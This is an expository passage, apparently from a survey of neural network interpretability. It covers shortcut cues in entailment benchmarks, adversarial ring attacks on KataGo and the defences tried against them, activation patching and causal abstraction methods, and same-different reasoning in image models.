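Removing nouns leaves words like "not" in place, and every model kept more of its advantage on the examples with cues than on those without. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the negation words, and this pattern reversed in all seven models tested. None of the models could have memorised these examples. The models can therefore use cues in the wording when they lack the information needed to judge the relation.

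But with complete sentences, the models rarely needed those cues. A model that relied on them entirely would have to guess on the examples without them and would score about 33% there, but the lowest-scoring model got 93.2%. If all of its errors came from guessing, it guessed on about a tenth of those examples. This result is very different from the HANS scores of 2019.

It is still a weaker test than HANS in one respect, because these examples remove the cues without making them point to the wrong answer. A model might judge the relation correctly when there is no cue but still follow a misleading cue when there is one. The examples were also fairly easy, and most had a label from only one volunteer.

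On the older datasets, the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI after the nouns were removed, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on such cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on the first 400 examples of each task.

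### Rings of stones in Go

Templates and edited pairs require someone to suspect a cue in advance. The program that captured KataGo's ring-shaped groups found the weakness by searching for it instead. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo rather than at Go in general. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

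The attacker places a small group for KataGo to surround, and the surrounding stones form the ring. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97.3% of games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

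For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured its ring of stones. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the attacker chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without computer help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other players have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo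 and other leading programs. They must have learned a general strategy, since a memorised sequence of moves would not work against so many different opponents.

#### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

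Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. For the first defence, they alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutions. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the same research, gives the result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

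| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained ring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
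| KataGo after nine rounds | Alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend on how long each attacker trained, so they don't rank the defences precisely. Some defences still made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the version of KataGo from the nine rounds, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

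The successful attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy, but the defended networks' performance differed greatly between them. The additional training may have taught KataGo to recognise particular kinds of ring rather than to judge rings in general, much as BERT learned to reject passive premises.

#### What the networks fail to compute

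David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe. Its convolutions could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This can count each liberty once in a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel round and count the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is.

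Wu's edits to positions that KataGo misjudged are evidence that the ring itself matters. When he broke the ring, KataGo usually judged the position correctly, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. These minimally edited pairs make it less likely that KataGo failed just because the board looked unusual. They don't show that it was counting liberties twice, because other faulty methods could also fail only on rings.

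Tseng and colleagues argue that convolution is not the cause, because their transformer can connect distant points directly but has the same weakness. Even the original attacker, trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent then has the same weaknesses, so neither side learns to exploit them.

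The transformer result shows that the weakness can arise without convolution, but convolution may still contribute to it in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues note that the hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which adds attention to convolution, was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable. They arrived at self-play as an explanation by elimination, without testing it directly, and they accept that the problem might lie in deep learning more generally.

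Both designs may fail because rings are rare. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. A method that fails only in those games barely lowers performance in ordinary play, so training does little to replace it with a better one, whether the network uses convolution or attention.

The researchers who found the attack also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with an open ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the activations in the same places. These results suggest where KataGo's evaluations of the two positions begin to diverge, but they don't identify the calculation or prove that these activations cause the mistake.

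### What a failure or a pass can mean

A new test can contain cues of its own. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found one in an experiment on whether a model had memorised existing datasets. They hid a word in each example and asked the model to restore it. On the datasets of sentence pairs, it succeeded 43% to 70% of the time, but the missing word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the example, the success rate fell to between 23% and 35%. Running a simple classifier on part of the input, such as the hypothesis alone, can reveal such cues, but only those the classifier can detect.

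A network may also fail because the inputs are unfamiliar. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI and two other datasets, the model Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the examples. A similar default could account for part of the HANS result. A network that answered "entailed" to any short, artificial sentence pair would do well when the heuristics were right and badly when they were wrong. HANS cannot fully rule this out because every hypothesis in it uses only words from the premise, so it has no equally artificial pairs without the cue for comparison. BERT's better scores on some templates show that it did not always use a default, but adding such pairs would make the test stronger.

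In the four-symbol task, the strings 3,7,3,7 and 3,7,3,8 are equally unfamiliar, because the two pairs in each string share a symbol. The right answer is yes for both, but the counting rule gives yes for the first and no for the second. If a network is right about strings like the first and wrong about strings like the second, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for its errors.

Success is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the cues that the test puts in conflict with the relation. Suppose a network compares the first two symbols correctly but, instead of comparing the last two, checks whether the fourth symbol appeared earlier. This rule is right on all four training patterns and also on 3,3,3,7 and 3,7,3,8. It fails on 3,7,8,3, where both pairs differ but the final 3 appeared earlier. A tester who had only the counting rule in mind might never try that string. KataGo's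 developers faced the same problem in 2023, when their defended network beat the original attacker in all 50 games but soon lost almost half its games to a retrained attacker.

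## Intervening on activations: ablation, patching and interchange

Conflict inputs rule out only the cues a tester has thought of, and a probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Researchers can also overwrite activations while the network runs and see how this affects the output. In the four-symbol task, doing this with two ordinary strings can distinguish comparing from counting.

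The strings 3,3,5,7 and 5,9,4,4 each have one matching pair and one that differs, so the right answer to both is no. Each also has three distinct symbols, so the counting rule gives no as well. We then run the network on 3,3,5,7 again, but replace the activations that carry the first pair with their values from the run on 5,9,4,4. If those activations record whether the pair matches, the network now has "different" for both pairs and should answer yes. If they record which symbols occurred, it now has 5 and 9 from one string and 5 and 7 from the other, which makes three distinct symbols, so it should still answer no. The two differing pairs have to share the 5, because otherwise the counting rule would find four distinct symbols and also predict yes.

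The result depends on where we make the swap. Swapping at the first layer, before any processing, is the same as giving the network the conflict input 5,9,5,7. A swap at a later layer tests what the network has computed by that point. A network might also count the distinct symbols in each pair separately. That count is another way to encode "different" or "same", so the swap would rightly produce a yes.

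### Five ways to overwrite an activation

Let a(x) be a component's activation when the network runs on input x, and let y(x) be the output, such as a logit. Let y(x; a ← v) be the output when we run the network on x but overwrite the component's activation with v. The effect of the intervention is y(x; a ← v) − y(x). The common methods differ mainly in the choice of v.

| Method | Value of v | Question it answers |
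|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What does the network do without this component's contribution? |
| Mean ablation | (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> a(x<sub>i</sub>), the average over n inputs | What does it do if the component reveals nothing about this particular input? |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | What does it do if the component carries information about an unrelated input? |
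| Activation patching | a(x′), with x′ chosen to differ from x in a known way | Does the component carry that difference? |
| Interchange intervention | a(x′), with an algorithm predicting the new output | Does the component play the part that the algorithm assigns to it? |

Mueller (2024) illustrates patching in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a language model that continues "The manager" with "is". If copying in a component's activation from a run on "The managers" makes "are" more likely, that component carries information about grammatical number. Jenner and colleagues used patching on Leela.

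Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's default value. If a neuron's output is always close to 5, later layers were trained with that value, and setting it to zero disrupts them even if the neuron carries no information. Replacing the output with its mean avoids this problem, but the mean may also be unnatural. For example, if the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean can be the centre, which no input produces. Resampling uses the component's actual value on another input, but the result depends on which input is chosen, so researchers average over several.

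### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is **necessary** for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is **sufficient** if it can produce the behaviour without the other components under study. To test sufficiency, researchers either keep the component and ablate the others, or patch its activation into a run where the behaviour was absent. Patching is the easier test to pass, because the rest of the network keeps running and may do much of the computation.

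Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare a circuit S with a random set C that has the same number of components of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without C − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact network

If accuracy is 90% in the intact network, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

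Neither property shows what a component computes. Zeroing the state that carries the first pair would ruin both a network that compares pairs and one that counts symbols, since both need information about the first pair. The swap can tell them apart because comparing and counting would then produce different outputs.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) built a general method on such swaps. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, looks for places in the network that could hold each of the algorithm's intermediate results, and uses interchange interventions to check whether those places have the predicted effects.

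Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two before adding the third. We run it on 1, 2, 3 but replace the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If we are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the replacement had no effect, and 15 would suggest that these activations carry the whole sum. A probe might also predict the third number from these activations, but an output of 12 shows that the network doesn't get the third number from them.

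If the network matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs and every intermediate result, the algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of the network. Real networks seldom match perfectly, so researchers report **interchange accuracy**, the share of swaps with the predicted output. For an algorithm H with an intermediate result V, and N possible inputs,

interchange accuracy = (1/N²) Σ<sub>b</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> [H(b; V ← V(s)) = y(b; a ← a(s))]

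Here b is the input the network runs on, s is the input that supplies the activation, y is the network's final answer, and the bracket equals 1 if its two sides agree and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to a difficult test of entailment, with sentences that combine words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT and a recurrent network both exceeded 99% accuracy on the training examples, but BERT scored 88.5% on the test and the recurrent network 46.3%. Swapping activations showed that BERT partly followed a logical algorithm that works out how matching phrases relate and then combines the results. The same method found no such structure in the recurrent network. The network with the relational structure therefore did better on the test, but this is a comparison of only two networks.

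#### A network that computes "and" by another route

A network can give the right answer to every input and still fail this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two internal units:

- h<sub>1</sub> = 0.45x<sub>1</sub> + 0.05x<sub>2</sub>
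- h<sub>2</sub> = 0.05x<sub>1</sub> + 0.5x<sub>2</sub>

The network outputs "true" if h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 if both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network gives the right answer for all four input pairs.

The hypothesis is that h<sub>1</sub> stands for the first input and h<sub>2</sub> for the second. Suppose we run the network on (false, true) but take h<sub>1</sub> from a run on (true, false). Both inputs should now count as true, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network outputs "false". To output "true", the network needs the small contribution that each unit receives from the other input, and the swap removes it. Each unit has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps in total. The network's output differs from the prediction in 6 of them, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%.

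That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "true" in only eight of the 32 swaps, so a network that answered "false" after every swap would score 75%. This network gets only two of the eight "true" cases right. Interchange accuracy therefore needs a baseline. In the four-symbol task, if half of all pairs match, copying the first pair's state should change the answer only half the time, so activations with no influence on the answer would still score 50%.

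Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network on the result of a single swap. This raised its interchange accuracy to 100% without changing any of its four ordinary answers. Each unit still receives a little of the other input, but no longer enough to make a swap give the wrong answer.

### Variables spread over many neurons

In the four-symbol network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, the units to swap are obvious. Each pair of numbers has two units, which are both zero only if the numbers match. On 3,3,5,7 the units are (0, 0) and (0, 2), and on 5,9,4,4 they are (0, 4) and (0, 0). Copying the first two units from the second run into the first gives (0, 4) and (0, 2). The numbers now differ within both pairs, so the answer becomes yes.

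Training rarely produces such a simple structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not find this algorithm in a trained network by swapping sets of neurons, but found it after rotating the activation space.

A two-neuron example shows why a rotation helps. Let u be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if not, and let v be the same for the second pair. Suppose one neuron holds u + v, the other holds u − v, and the network answers yes only when u − v is zero. The neurons hold (0, 2) on 3,3,5,7 and (0, −2) on 5,9,4,4. Copying either neuron, or both, from the second input into the first leaves the answer at no. But if we recover u and v from the neurons, copy only u, and convert back, we get (−2, 0) and the network answers yes. Swapping whole neurons therefore fails to reveal that the network compares the pairs.

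**Distributed alignment search**, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

ĥ = W<sup>−1</sup>[(I − D)Wh<sub>b</sub> + DWh<sub>s</sub>]

Here h<sub>b</sub> and h<sub>s</sub> are a layer's activations in the two runs, and W is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation, that converts them to new coordinates. D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The search leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts W to minimise

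loss = −(1/N) Σ<sub>k</sub> log p(c<sub>k</sub> | x<sub>k</sub>, ĥ<sub>k</sub>)

where c<sub>k</sub> is the output that the algorithm predicts for swap k. The researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new swaps. They have also used DAS on vision models that judge whether two objects are the same.

### When other components make up for the loss

If a network plays just as well without a component, it is tempting to conclude that the component doesn't matter. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that this can be badly wrong. They studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays. They distinguished two effects of changing an activation from a(x) to v:

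- The total effect, y(x; a ← v) − y(x), lets every later component respond to the change.
- The direct effect holds all other components at their original values.

The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a component could also disrupt later ones. When the researchers replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 2 logits to the answer would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

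This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation because it might teach a network to cope with losing parts.

#### Backups or released brakes?

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which a language model should complete "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the margin between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

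Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much its own ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%. When they removed the main heads and froze the heads they had identified at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads produce the repair.

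Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their view, some components constantly push against a signal, and removing the signal also removes the reason for the push. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ. If a(x) is a neuron's activation on a statement and m is the midpoint between its activations on the true and false versions, they set the neuron to

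v = m + λ(a(x) − m)

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a typical later component followed a straight line:

E(λ) = c + γλ

A negative slope γ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three strengths, and these lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well.

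The formula also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for the true version of a statement and 3 for the false version, so m = 4. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −4 for the true version and λ = 4 for the false one. Zero ablation therefore quadruples the signal's strength in both cases, and reverses its sign for the true version, instead of removing it.

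The two accounts can look the same in an experiment that only deletes the signal. For example, a component with c = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact network, where λ = 1, and 0.5 once the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup even though its response is a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues found straight-line responses, all with negative slopes, in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task. Their evidence against a sudden switch is good for the components that fit a line, but their main results come from one task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth.

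Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that when attention heads are removed, other components compensate both by opposing the right name less and by supporting it more. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, and the network recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting loss. Heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, the net response of all other components accounted for 0.51, and a final rescaling step accounted for the rest. But the 0.51 is a sum over many components, so it may include reduced opposition from components that the researchers did not classify as suppressors.

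They also found that the amount of repair depends on a model's size. When they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, a model with 410 million weights recovered the whole loss, while one with 12 billion recovered all but about 0.38 logits. Depending on the network, a small drop after an ablation can therefore mean that the component matters little or that the network made up for its loss. Measuring direct effects, or freezing later components at their original values, helps to distinguish the two cases.

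### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching can put a network in a state that no input could produce. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and natural activations always lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Patching the second neuron's value from the second input into the run on the first gives (r, r), which is √2 times r from the origin, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, for nearly every shape the natural range could have, exhaustive swapping of this kind eventually produces activations outside it. They also measured such departures for DAS and two other common methods.

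This is harmless if the unnatural part, v, doesn't change the next layer's output. For a layer with weights W, this is true when Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh.

More worryingly, a patch can work by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. The third unit is always zero for natural inputs from either class. They then add the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, a common way to test whether a direction carries the class. The sum rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, as expected if the direction carries the class. But all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit, which plays no part in recognising natural inputs from class A.

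Their partial remedy adds a second aim to the search for W, which is to bring each patched state closer to the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the same values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this made the patched states more like natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, it also helped a mapping found on some classes to work on others. Grant and colleagues stress that the remedy reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but can't eliminate it.

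The four-symbol swap has this problem too. If the copied activations still encode the symbols themselves, the network receives 5 and 9 together with 5 and 7, and no training string had a symbol in both pairs. It might answer no because it is counting, or because the combination is unfamiliar. Taking the first pair from 8,9,4,4 is a useful control, because then no symbol repeats and both methods predict yes. If the network answers yes after that swap and no after the original one, the shared symbol must be affecting its answer, which would not happen in a network that only compares pairs.

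### Causes that hide one another

Mueller points out that ablating one component at a time misses causes when either of two components is enough to produce the effect. Similarly, if two rocks hit a bottle at once and either alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it.

The same can happen with two neurons, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, that both feed a third, B = min(1, A<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>). If both are at 1, removing either one alone leaves B at 1. Mueller recommends injecting activations where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. When both neurons are at 0, setting A<sub>1</sub> to 1 raises B to 1 and reveals A<sub>1</sub>'s influence. Ablating several components together also works, but there are too many combinations to try. To find backups that respond when another component is removed, researchers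 can start from components they already know to be important, as Gong and colleagues did.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet found two simultaneously sufficient causes in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. But researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which can exclude many small contributions.

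A search can also miss intermediate steps in a computation if it keeps only components with a clear effect on the final output. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, an earlier search of this kind found a late feature that helps continue numbered lists, but not how the network computes that feature. Mueller reran the search with the feature's activation as the target and found a chain of earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing sequences. Since a relational computation depends on such intermediate steps, measuring only the final output can make it look simpler than it is.

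### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS usually allows only linear maps between activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that without this limit, a network can implement every algorithm for its task. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible nonlinear maps on the task of comparing two pairs, and reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy even in networks with random weights.

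Like a powerful probe, a flexible map can itself compute whether the first pair matches. Changing that result and mapping back can then produce activations that make the network give the predicted answer. In that case, high interchange accuracy reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

Testing on new examples from the same source doesn't expose this, because Sutter and colleagues' maps also worked on inputs that weren't used to train them. A better check, as with probes, is to repeat the search on an untrained network with the same architecture.

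Restricting the search to linear maps is a reasonable precaution, but it assumes the network stores the relevant results linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do. Linear maps can also mislead. Grant and colleagues cite work in which a linear patch changes the output by combining a direction that varies between inputs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but normally stays constant.

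Researchers should therefore choose the kind of map before they see the results, and test it on a new type of input. In the four-symbol task, they could fit the map on ordinary strings and then swap activations between strings whose pairs share symbols. If the network stores whether the first pair matches, the same map should still predict the network's answers.

### Circuits that serve every task

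A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, because other tasks may need it too. Li and Subramani tested this with five language models and six tasks, including addition, the task with Mary and John, and school science questions. They identified circuits first among whole attention heads and MLP layers, then among individual MLP neurons, using EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate the effect of patching from gradients or similar signals. For each task, they compared the drop in accuracy from ablating its own circuit with the average drop from ablating the circuits for the other five.

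| Circuit made of | Method | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit | Share of each example's circuit that recurs in most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The large components were important for most of the tasks, but when the circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In one model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. Such a circuit reveals little about how the network adds numbers or finds the right name. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

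The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. For the same task, the large-component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. A circuit is one of several possible descriptions of what matters to a task, so researchers should check how much of it other methods also find.

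A network might use the same mechanism to compare things in many tasks, and that shared mechanism would be a relational computation worth finding. To distinguish it from general machinery, researchers should also ablate it during tasks that need no comparison. If performance on those tasks drops just as much, the ablation has not isolated the comparison.

### Ablating a bag of heuristics

Suppose a network answers by adding up 30 small rules, each of which adds 0.1 to the log odds of the right answer. Together they give log odds of 3, a probability of 95.3%. Removing one rule lowers the log odds to 2.9 and the probability to 94.8%. Removing half of them still leaves a probability of 82%, so the network's answer doesn't change. Someone who ablated one rule at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that none of the rules mattered.

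Ablating groups of components and measuring log odds is more informative. If the rules' effects add up, removing ten should do ten times the damage of removing one. If the components are backups for one another, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as it did in GPT-2 small. But additive damage doesn't prove that a network uses many rules, because a single relational result spread over 30 neurons could give the same pattern.

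The inputs on which an ablation does damage are a better guide. Ablating a rule that recognises 3,3 as a matching pair should affect only strings that contain 3,3, whereas ablating a mechanism that compares symbols should affect pairs of every kind. Averaging over a whole test set hides this difference. Researchers who ablate single neurons in Othello networks can check for it by comparing the damage at positions where a neuron's supposed rule applies with the damage at positions where it does not.

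Neurons rarely recur across Li and Subramani's circuits, as one would expect if different examples used different rules. Errors in the search or features spread over many neurons could also explain this, so it is only weak evidence for a bag of heuristics.

Even when ablating a rule causes clear, selective damage, this shows only that the rule affects the output where it applies. To show that a set of rules explains the network's performance, researchers need to keep those rules, ablate everything else at the same level of detail, and measure how much of the performance remains, including on conflict inputs. They can also swap the state for 3,3 with the state for 8,8. If the network stores only "same", the answer should not change, whatever the second pair is. If it relies on separate rules for particular combinations of symbols, the swap should fail wherever no rule covers the new combination.

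## Same or different: visual relations in image models

Deciding whether two objects in a picture match is the visual counterpart of telling AA from AB. For years, image networks either did badly at this or managed it only on pictures like those in their training data. Some newer networks do it well, and researchers have intervened on their activations to find out how.

### Small convolutional networks

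Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained small convolutional networks on 23 puzzles about line drawings. Some puzzles depend on where the shapes are, such as whether the largest of three is in the middle, and others on whether shapes are identical. With a million training images per puzzle, the networks did consistently worse on the identity puzzles, and hardly better than guessing on a few of them. People needed an average of about six examples to learn the puzzle on which the networks did worst, according to *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018).

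These puzzles differ in more than the relation, so Kim, Ricci and Serre also made images that could test both kinds of relation. Each image contained two small square patterns of random pixels. Some networks had to learn to tell whether the patterns were identical, and others had to learn to tell whether they were side by side or one above the other. Every network trained on position learned the task quickly, but more than half of the training runs on identity never did better than chance once the images were more than 60 pixels wide.

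Larger patterns did not cause the same problem. Going from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to over 500 trillion, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. A larger image increases the number of relative arrangements of two 4×4 patterns, from about 1,400 in a 30-pixel image to about 62,000 in a 180-pixel one. Kim, Ricci and Serre suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates", each of which subtracts one region of the image from another at a certain distance and direction, so that identical patterns cancel out.

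The researchers describe this as a form of rote memorisation, but a template compares two patterns, whatever they are. Consistently replacing the patterns with others doesn't change its answer. It fails only when the patterns are moved to an arrangement that has no template. The templates remain a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred them from what made training harder. When they fed each pattern to its own copy of the network and combined the results later, larger images no longer made training harder.

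### Deeper networks and new kinds of image

Deeper networks soon did better. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* cites results above 99% for ResNets on the basic same-different puzzle, while the shallower AlexNet stayed at chance. But the test images in those experiments came from the same source as the training images.

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained ResNets on the original line drawings and tested them on nine other kinds of image. ResNet-50 had an AUROC above 0.9 on new drawings of the original kind and also did well on similar outlines. Its AUROC was 0.7 or less when the shapes were filled in or coloured, or when they were arrows or angular lines.

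Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all ten kinds of image, both to tell same from different and to tell whether the lower object was to the right of the upper one. On four new kinds of image, the networks were almost perfect at judging position, but on three of the four they scored 0.7 or less at telling same from different. Unfamiliar images alone therefore don't explain the low scores well, although comparing shapes does take finer detail than comparing positions. The networks' mistakes were mostly to call different objects the same. In one case, adding a single horizontal line to a familiar kind of shape was enough to cause this mistake.

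Giving each object its own copy of the network helped but did not solve the problem. Puebla and Bowers's conclusion that the relation is beyond current convolutional networks now looks too strong. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) found that a transformer pretrained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions could transfer the relation to new kinds of image.

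### A puzzle with the answer in its options

Good scores on harder visual puzzles can also mislead. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset, consists of 3×3 grids of shapes with the last cell missing. The network has to work out the pattern in the grid and pick the missing cell from eight options. Each wrong option differs from the right one in a single attribute. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square.

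"Large", "black" and "triangle" are the most common values across the eight options, so a network can find the answer without using the grid. Networks that received only the options did far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. When other researchers rebuilt the options so that no value stood out, the accuracy of such networks fell to about chance.

A network has to compare the options with one another to find the most common values. The shortcut therefore involves a relational computation, but not the one the puzzle is meant to test.

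### Two tasks for image transformers

An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as Leela treats a square of the chessboard. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on two tasks. The 256 possible objects combine 16 shapes with 16 colours. The discrimination task shows two objects, which count as the same only if both shape and colour match. The harder task, relational match-to-sample, shows two pairs and asks whether they have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, as in the task with four symbols. Random noise in the colours prevents a network from solving the tasks by comparing single pixels.

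Two random pairs seldom share an object when drawn from 256 objects, so the counting rule would also do well on the harder task.

Lepori and colleagues compared six 12-layer transformers that differed mainly in their earlier training. They then trained each one on 6,400 images for a task. They also tested the networks, without further training, on realistic scenes with two 3D objects on a table. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

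| Earlier training | Images, in millions | Two objects | Two pairs | Two objects, realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
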